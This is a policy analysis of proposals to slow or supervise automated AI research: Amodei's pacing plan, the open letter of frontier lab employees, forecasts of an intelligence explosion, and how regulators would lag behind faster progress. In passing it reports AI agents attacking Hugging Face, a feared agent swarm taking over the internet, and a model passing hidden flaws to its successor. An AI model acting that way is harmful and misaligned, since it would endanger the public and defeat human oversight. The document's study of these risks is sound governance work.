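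For governing AI acceleration, America's absence from an international agreement is more damaging than China's. The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, and most of the other companies known to be automating research on a large scale are also American. An agreement that included the United States but not China would cover most of the acceleration anyone has measured, though it would become harder to sustain as Chinese developers, who are only months behind, caught up. An agreement that included China but not the United States would leave the leading companies free to continue as before.

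The United States and China have reached a narrow agreement on AI before. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up anything it wanted to keep. Agreeing to warn each other about a loss of control over AI might also require little sacrifice, whereas agreeing to report accelerated AI development would reveal which country was ahead.

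A coalition without either country could still train evaluators, set up a warning system for others to join later, and agree on how to measure acceleration. Some members also have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, though using that position against American developers would be an extraordinary step for an ally. The European Commission can already demand information from companies that sell models in Europe, which gives the coalition a better chance of learning about acceleration than any new declaration would.

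## Proposals to slow or supervise automated AI research

Much of the pressure on the American government to prepare for accelerated AI development comes from people whose work is causing the acceleration. In 2026 more than a thousand AI company employees asked for the means to slow automated research, and Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law that would provide some of them. These proposals would let outsiders see much more of the research, but one forecaster estimates that the main proposed speed limit would delay full automation by only about two months.

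### A request for brakes

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people who work at companies building frontier models published an open letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) states that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Its signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research.

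The letter asks for the ability to slow automated AI research but doesn't say when to use it, and it contains no threshold, budget or deadline. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories do not call for a pause and do not agree with one another. The loose wording probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but wrote only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

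Some signatories added comments. Sutskever warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged frontier developers in a letter of 4 September to coordinate the pace of their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

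### Amodei's plan, measure by measure

Amodei (2026) took up the letter's title eight days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet. This is a guess, since nobody has measured the capabilities involved.

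In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available at the time. Now he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states.

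His November essay turned this into an outline for American legislation. Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions and supports most of them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Each provision would have changed something in autumn 2026, but some would not have changed the pace of research.

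**Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model whenever it began training it or using it internally. Google could not have waited until release to fully assess Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic would have had to assess each future model behind its November determination as soon as training began. The assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security, but not the rate of progress. Companies would also have to publicly report serious incidents, but a doubling in the pace of progress would not count as one, so the public might still have learned of it from a share filing.

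**Outside testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. This would replace the voluntary agreements the American centre now relies on. A single test measures only how capable a model is, but repeated tests on the same scale would let an agency calculate how fast each company is progressing. The centre would need far more than its current $10 million a year.

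Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators inside the company, so a rule requiring them would have mattered most at Google, Meta and xAI. An evaluator at Google could have checked the finding that AI had brought no significant end-to-end acceleration there. Amodei wants evaluators to judge whether safety practices are adequate and work as described. Congress would have to add assessing the rate of progress to their task.

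A power to block would let the government stop a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The obvious candidate was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released less than four weeks after first suspecting that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Officials could have delayed the release until they had examined the safeguards. The power would have been harder to use at Anthropic, where METR thought the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The concern there was the pace of development, but the power applies to models.

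Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls about blocking while risk assessment is so crude, but would rather a government make them than the companies. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

**A waiting period.** Under this proposal, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. If the wait had started when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it would have ended on 2 November at 60 days or 2 December at 90. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so its developers could have used GPT-6 Astra for two weeks at most. In practice the wait would start earlier, when training ended.

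The plan's last element is a set of capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. This resembles the companies' own frameworks, except that the company would no longer judge whether it had met the requirements. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, a quantity that is easier to measure than safety.

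### How much time a wait would buy

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has modelled the effect of these delays. The figures are medians from wide ranges, and the model assumes that AI research will keep accelerating.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
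| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | Not estimated separately |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that effect. The first row overstates the effect of the wait because it assumes the wait applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company might release many modest upgrades and argue that none was "significantly" more capable.

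A wait also lets researchers keep using older models. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, increased use of other models offset most of the fall in computing use. Still, a fixed wait has the advantage of restricting research more as progress speeds up. If a much better model arrives every six months, a 90-day wait keeps each one out of research for half its time as the best model, but if one arrives every three months, each is out of date by the time researchers may use it.

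Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day version almost laughable. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow to 85. The wait is useful as a trial of the method but provides very little protection.

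### Visibility, constraint and preparation

The September paper by Alan Chan of GovAI and 21 co-authors is broader than Amodei's plan. The co-authors include Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, so some of the people who would have to follow the rules helped propose them.

Chan and his co-authors put visibility first, because governments cannot time any other measure without it. They suggest that companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, to answer three questions:

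1. Is an intelligence explosion likely? Companies would report what limits their research, and how they divide spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers.
2. Has one begun? They would report how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient.
3. Are people still in control? They would explain how they decide to widen internal use, where AI influences important research decisions, and who oversees it. They would also report internal incidents.

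The spending figures would help to estimate r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, each improvement in AI enlarges the research workforce, but new ideas also become harder to find. If r is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress gradually slows. At 1 the two effects balance, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Central estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

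The data behind those estimates are limited, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the explosion altogether. Better data could just as easily prove either side right, so both sceptics and those who are alarmed have more reason to support this proposal than any other.

The paper's second priority is constraint. Governments could make continued development conditional on good monitoring, keep some automated research on isolated networks, and prepare ways to pause particular jobs in data centres. They could also limit how much capabilities rise in a given period. This speed limit differs from Amodei's, which restricts what a company does with a new model but not how fast it builds the next one.

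On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 index points a year, up from about 15. If a regulator allowed 15 points a year, Anthropic would reach that limit in a little over six months. But a company learns a model's score only after training much of it, so the limit would probably work as a restriction on using finished models. It would also give companies a reason to want low scores. And since METR's ratio depended so much on the method, whether a company had broken the law could depend on which index the regulator chose.

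The third priority is to prepare emergency plans, defences against engineered diseases, and AI tools that help citizens and branches of government check those in power. Chan and his co-authors want this work done in advance because an intelligence explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly argued that political institutions move too slowly to keep up with AI.

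### Where routine work ends

Any limit on recursive self-improvement must define it. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and nobody proposes to ban that. Most of what companies did in autumn 2026 lay between these uses and full recursive self-improvement.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started a project to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson also asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations is sensible because the same model can be harmless in one and dangerous in another. Suppose a model rewrites a piece of chip code and an engineer tests the result. If the same model instead chooses its successor's training data, runs the training and grades the outcome,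 a hidden flaw could pass to the next model without anyone seeing it.

Counting code would not show this difference. Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of its research and development is a closer measure, but an inspector would also want to know which parts of the work Claude led.

The Institute for Security and Technology plans to write risk management guidance with developers. It sees broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, "but no consensus on what that should look like" (*Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*). Until some consensus emerges, a law would have to rely on cruder criteria, such as Amodei's number of days. The Future of Life Institute, which supports the project (*IST Launches RSI Initiative*), has already decided that companies should not wait for that consensus.

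### Calls for immediate limits

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. More than 50,000 people had signed the call when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A year later, the institute's *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) backed a demand from the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, that countries press companies to restrict recursive self-improvement now, until the research to make it safe is done.

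Brakel's statement of 28 September does not specify how much self-improvement a company could still use or who would decide when the safety research was complete. A strict reading would have stopped much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, but the statement could also be read loosely enough that it might have stopped nothing. It improves on Amodei's plan by putting the burden of proof on the developer.

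Lifland goes further and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would restart only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and a pause would delay the benefits. Their underlying disagreement is about the technical problem. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, whereas Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress.

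### Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees, but here the complaint is that a leading company wants rules that would keep smaller rivals out. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) raises the same question from the right. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026) argued in response to the July letter that regulation raises the cost of entry and helps the largest firms. Huxiu also thought the signatories were describing a real danger, which can be true even if regulation helps those firms.

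Parts of Amodei's plan count against the accusation. A company trying to protect itself would want federal law to override state law and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with the law should not shield a company from liability, as Mowshowitz quotes him. Brakel, who distrusts the companies, also insists that there be no liability shield.

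The waiting period's effect on competition depends on what "significantly greater capabilities" means. If it means greater than anything else at the frontier, only the leader has to wait and its rivals can catch up. If it means greater than the same company's earlier models, every company near the frontier has to wait, which tends to preserve their relative positions. Congress could choose the first meaning, which would disadvantage Anthropic most while it is ahead.

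Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. Karpf wants the public to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, even if his concern is genuine, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay. This argument supports having legislators write the rules themselves and make them stricter where they see fit.

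A government can also abuse such powers, and Chan and his co-authors warn that it might slow every company except one it favours. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that this worry is more than theoretical, which is a good reason to publish criteria and allow appeals to a court before giving anyone the power to block.

The plan's prospects are uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, argues that the threat of a presidential veto should steer Congress towards light rules. A requirement to report indicators would fit that approach far better than power over training runs would.

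### China and the problem of checking

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in September and warned about China (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Amodei's own figures support the objection, since he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Lifland's estimates are right, a 60 to 90 day wait would use up 3.5 to 5 months of that lead before AI could do most white-collar work, which is more than half of a six-month lead.

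Amodei's reply is to slow China by other means, mainly tighter chip controls, and to use part of the lead for safety work. This is reasonable for delays of a few months, but it can't provide the years that Lifland thinks necessary, which is why Lifland regards a deal with China as probably unavoidable. The two approaches also conflict. Amodei's September plan asked China to cooperate on safety while America maintained its export controls, and China called the pacing proposals a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). Since then, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay.

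A limit on research would need much more than a hotline, because each side would have to know what the other's data centres were doing, and training runs are easy to hide. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement, and Chan et al. want the tools ready before anyone needs them, but neither proposal would help if a crisis came before this work was done.

Checking at home is easier because embedded evaluators could read the logs showing which model did which job, and so tell whether staff had used a new model during its waiting period. They would have more trouble judging the purpose of a job. Anthropic's 14-day rule still allows safety and security work, and Parekh reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of them found by its models. A waiting period should permit such work, but a model that repairs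 the software used for training may also make training faster. An evaluator would have to decide whether the model was mainly repairing the software or speeding up training.

### Asking for rules while racing

Sacks responded to Amodei's first essay by telling the companies to slow down, since they were the frontier, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, doubts that they will, because their competing incentives discourage it.

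The standard reply to the charge of hypocrisy is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the companies. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. It is therefore not hypocritical for a company to ask for a binding rule and keep racing until one takes effect.

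Sacks is right that one company can slow down without permission, but rivals who agree to do so together risk breaking competition law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Saunders notes that Congress already had an antitrust bill of the kind the companies wanted, while the House was preparing to vote on who pays for data centres' power connections. Passing that bill would be an easy way to test whether the companies are serious about slowing down together.

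The dilemma is a weaker excuse than the companies sometimes suggest, because it applies only to steps that would make a company fall behind its competitors. Reporting the rate of progress would set a company back very little. Anthropic let METR publish its index scores and remained at the front. OpenAI and Google employ many of the people who signed the July letter, but neither company has published a comparable estimate.

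## How the institutions would perform if progress sped up further

How well these institutions would cope depends on how much AI progress speeds up. Forecasts range from superintelligence within a year to full automation around 2040.

### Next year or 2040

Cotra gives one of the shortest forecasts, superintelligence within a year, but calls it a "naive extrapolation". If AI has already made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, they should build the next model sooner, and that model should speed them up again. The forecast assumes that this keeps compounding.

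The AI Futures Project reaches a similar date using several methods. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term for a system that would leave a company with no human researchers better off than if it had the world's best researchers and no AI. One of their extrapolations gives the second half of 2027 even if progress doesn't speed up.

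Their record is a reason to be cautious about exact dates. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November at less than 4%. They now interpret METR's estimate as a speed-up of that size. Other forecasters were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

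The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for AI progress this autumn. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without showing much ability to pose new ones. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because a company needs methods that work and doesn't need to know why they work. The comparison with mathematics is good for small, quick experiments. It is weaker for methods that can only be tested in a large training run, since checking a proof takes little computing power and a training run ties up thousands of chips.

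Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can cause an explosion in AI progress if the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of such an explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

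A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily lead soon to superhuman AI in other fields. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who expect a long wait between the two usually argue that AI will also need data from those other fields, which may be slow to collect. METR's assessment covers only AI research, so it cannot settle how long the wait would be.

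### Can the loop sustain itself?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that AI helps to build better AI. They disagree about how strong the effect is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating even if developers hired nobody and bought no more chips. They follow the loop through three steps:

1. More research produces better algorithms. In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a tripling of one goes with a tripling of the other.
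2. Better algorithms produce better models. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. Better models produce more research. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points have to roughly triple research effort again, which takes about 15% per point.

The third step is the least certain. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, and estimate that each point raises productivity by about 9%. They think the staff probably overestimated the gain.

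At 15% per point, 16 points would have made research more than nine times as productive (1.15 multiplied by itself 16 times). Cotra's later estimate of tenfold would slightly exceed that threshold. But Anthropic's models had gained more points by October, which raises the threshold, and the tenfold figure covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. METR's assessment suggests that the loop is closer to sustaining itself than it looked in the summer, but doesn't show that it is self-sustaining. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent points may be worth more. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

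Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace and OpenAI's of a fivefold acceleration are based on how fast a company is progressing, and they are much weaker evidence of whether it will keep accelerating. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. A company can become more productive, and so faster, without changing this number, and the number can pass 1 at any level of capability.

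The most likely limit on faster progress is a shortage of computing power for experiments. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for experiments. Any company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which twice the usual computing power for experiments would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. If that happened at Anthropic, AI explains less of the doubling than METR thinks.

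Tadepalli also distrusts the productivity figures that staff report. If AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, enough to raise overall progress by 10–12%. This question is better than asking people how many times faster AI makes them, but it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it understates how much AI helps in total. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher.

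Nobody has a good measure of how far labour can replace chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, with conflicting results. Davidson finds it plausible that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and concludes that the evidence on an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

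Progress could also slow if developers run short of good data, AI quickly uses up the improvements it is best at finding, or local opposition blocks data centres. Such opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Writing for METR (2026) in July, two of the economists said they did not find the evidence for any technical limit overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

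### Delay multiplied by speed

Governments don't have a single speed to plan for, so the table below shows how the institutions would perform at two. The first is a twofold speedup in AI progress, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic now. The second is a tenfold speedup, about five times Anthropic's current pace, included as a stress test. A shortage of chips might prevent progress from getting that fast.

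If AI progress becomes s times as fast, then while an institution completes a step that takes t months, AI advances as much as it previously would have in s × t months.

| Step | How long it takes | Old-pace progress at twofold speed | Old-pace progress at tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 6 days | 1 month |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new frontier model for research | 14 days | 4 weeks | 4.6 months |
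| California's incident deadline, and the longest one in the EU's Code | 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| Outside review of an Anthropic risk report | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 5 months | 25 months |
| Summaries of internal risk for California and New York | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| Anthropic's risk reports | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 30 to 60 months |
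| The White House task force's study | 120 days | 8 months | 39 months |
| Wait from December 2026 for the Manchester Compact | 11 months | 22 months | 110 months |
| Reassessment of a company's framework under the EU's Code | 12 months | 24 months | 120 months |
| A first year of enforcement without fines, as under the EU's platform law | 12 months | 24 months | 120 months |

The short deadlines would still work fairly well, but most of them are for reporting incidents, and faster research does not count as an incident. A government would more likely learn about acceleration from a risk report or a quarterly summary, which take much longer to arrive.

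The delays also add up. If research speeds up just after Anthropic finishes a risk report, the next one may be six months away, and an outside review can take another month. Those seven months would bring as much progress as 14 months at the old pace if research ran twice as fast, and as much as 70 months if it ran ten times as fast. At tenfold speed, the 9-fold yearly scaleup used earlier implies that models would improve by a factor of 243 between two quarterly summaries, so the first summary would be of little use by the time the second arrived.

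The table assumes a constant speed, so it overstates how well the institutions would perform if progress is still accelerating. If a company starts at twofold speed and rises steadily to fourfold over six months, it averages threefold. It would then make 18 months of progress at the old speed in those six months, instead of the 12 it would make at a constant twofold speed.

The table also leaves out help from AI, which would work in the institutions' favour. Suppose reviewers spend 20 of their 30 days reading and checking, and the other 10 arguing about what the evidence means. If AI did the reading and checking ten times as fast, the review would take 12 days. With AI progress also running at ten times its old pace, the field would advance during the review by what used to take four months, instead of ten.

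In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Cotra argued for planning to redirect AI labour towards the problems AI creates. Reading risk reports would be an easy place to start, but AI would hardly shorten court hearings, consultations or summits. Reviewers would also need to trust the AI, and the British institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra gives them little reason to. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn more generally in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people cannot always leave such problems to future AI, because some will arise, or become impossible to fix, before good enough AI is available.

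### One unreleased model, three times the pace

Suppose that in March 2027 a company in San Francisco finishes a model it has no plans to sell. Agents running on the model take over much of the company's research, and the company's rate of progress triples. The company has revenues well above $500 million, sells older models in Europe and has signed the EU's Code. The agents follow their instructions, and nobody is hurt.

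The staff would notice within days that work was going faster, but they would not yet know how much faster models were improving. On dprkay's reading of Anthropic's index, the gap between new models' scores and the old trend would grow by about 2.5 points each month, but the company would need scores from several new models to be sure.

Outsiders would take longer than the companies to recognize an acceleration. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, Todd reviewed benchmark scores, revenue, staff surveys and the price of computing in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and judged it too early to tell whether progress had sped up. METR now dates the change of pace to about October 2025, half a year before Mythos.

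Say the company accepts by June that its pace has tripled. Nine months of old progress have gone by, and what it must do depends on whose framework it has:

- With Anthropic's framework, the company has crossed its threshold. It must cover this in its next risk report, and publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It can keep going at the same speed, unless it has a clear lead over every competitor or all of them are demonstrably more careful.
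- With OpenAI's, a tripling falls short of the Critical level. Unless the model is also a superhuman research scientist, the company needs only the High security it probably has already.
- With Google DeepMind's, a tripling would count as substantial on most readings. An internal body would have to accept a safety case before the company could keep using the model to automate research. None of the others comes closer to requiring a stop here.
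- With Meta's or xAI's, there is no threshold for acceleration to cross.

People outside the company would depend on it for most of what they knew.

| Who | When they would probably learn of the tripling | What they must then do | Can they stop the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Within weeks or months, if their agreement covers the rate of progress | Nothing, though they may publish what the company does not redact | No |
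| California's emergency office | Within about three months, but only if the company reports its pace as part of a catastrophic risk | Nothing specific | No |
| New York's AI office | Much the same, if anyone develops or runs the model in the state | Nothing specific, but it can write new reporting rules | No |
| European Commission | When it asks, or when a successor reaches the EU market | Nothing automatic | No clear power over research abroad, though it can restrict sales in the EU |
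| White House task force | When the company or a leak tells it | Nothing specific | Not by itself |
| American and British testing bodies | When the company offers access | Nothing specific | No |
| Other governments and the public | From the news, or a share filing if the company is listed | Nothing | No |

If the company decided to sell the model, far more people would examine it. The company would have to give the European AI Office a Model Report and California a transparency report, and government testers would probably get access. They would all mainly examine what the model can do, but they would at least know it existed. A company can therefore keep most regulators out of its research simply by not selling the model.

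Only the company's own executives and directors clearly have the authority to order a stop. If the company's published framework included a promise to stop, California could fine the company up to $1 million for breaking it. The president could try to issue an emergency order under the Defense Production Act, but the company could challenge it in court. Congress could pass a law, but even if that took only four months, which would be very quick, the company would make another year's worth of progress at the old pace before the law passed.

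Each institution has a different weakness. METR can get the data but cannot give orders. California's law covers internal use but gives officials no power to halt it. The European Commission has much stronger powers, but they depend on which models are on the EU market. Britain has experienced testers, but they see only what companies choose to show them. Cooperation would not give anyone the power to stop research in San Francisco, but it would help with some of these weaknesses. For example, the Commission could use its power to demand information and ask British testers to help interpret the answers.

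### Did the system work in 2026?

There is a good case that the existing institutions worked. Anthropic wrote down a threshold for AI research automation two years before it needed one. It then let METR examine its research from the inside, and five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the public was warned before faster research had done serious harm. Within another month, Anthropic had delayed its next model, Burnham had called for international guardrails and the White House had set deadlines for outside audits, whereas laws usually take years. A regulator with a new statute and no experience probably would not have learned as much from Anthropic as METR did by asking.

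Governments deserve only part of the credit for this, because most of their measures responded to something other than acceleration. The White House accord and California's new bill both followed security incidents. Only Burnham's government was clearly responding to acceleration, and its response is still a proposal.

The evidence also came late. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, when the much stronger Mythos Preview was already a month old. Its review of the August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out in November. If Anthropic had crossed its threshold by mid-July, it declared this almost four months late. At twice the old pace, that delay amounts to nearly eight months of progress at the old pace, and at ten times the old pace it would have been more than three years.

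All of this evidence depended on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic gave METR more freedom to publish in November than it had given Jurkovic and colleagues in October, and it has since promised more. But a company that felt threatened by the results could just as easily reduce that freedom.

Outsiders have examined only one company's rate of progress this closely. Tadepalli notes that Google's public models have caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's since the spring, and takes this as evidence that help from AI is not yet decisive in the race. That may be right, but Google is now back at the frontier and has published no estimate of its rate of progress that anyone could check.

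The strongest objection is that no one had to do much after the warning. Anthropic's framework required the company to assess and report on the acceleration. The six-week delay was voluntary, and no government had a duty to respond.

The favourable case is most convincing at roughly today's speed and for a company that wants to be open. At twice the old pace, a four-month delay is bad but survivable, because people still have time to argue about the evidence and change the rules. The case would be much harder to defend at five times the old pace, or for a company that kept its figures private.

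If Erdil's odds are right, governments probably have several years to fix this. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a superhuman AI researcher could exist before G20 leaders meet in November 2027 to discuss the Manchester Compact. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their odds matters less than it seems, because even a 20% chance means the world needs a plan.
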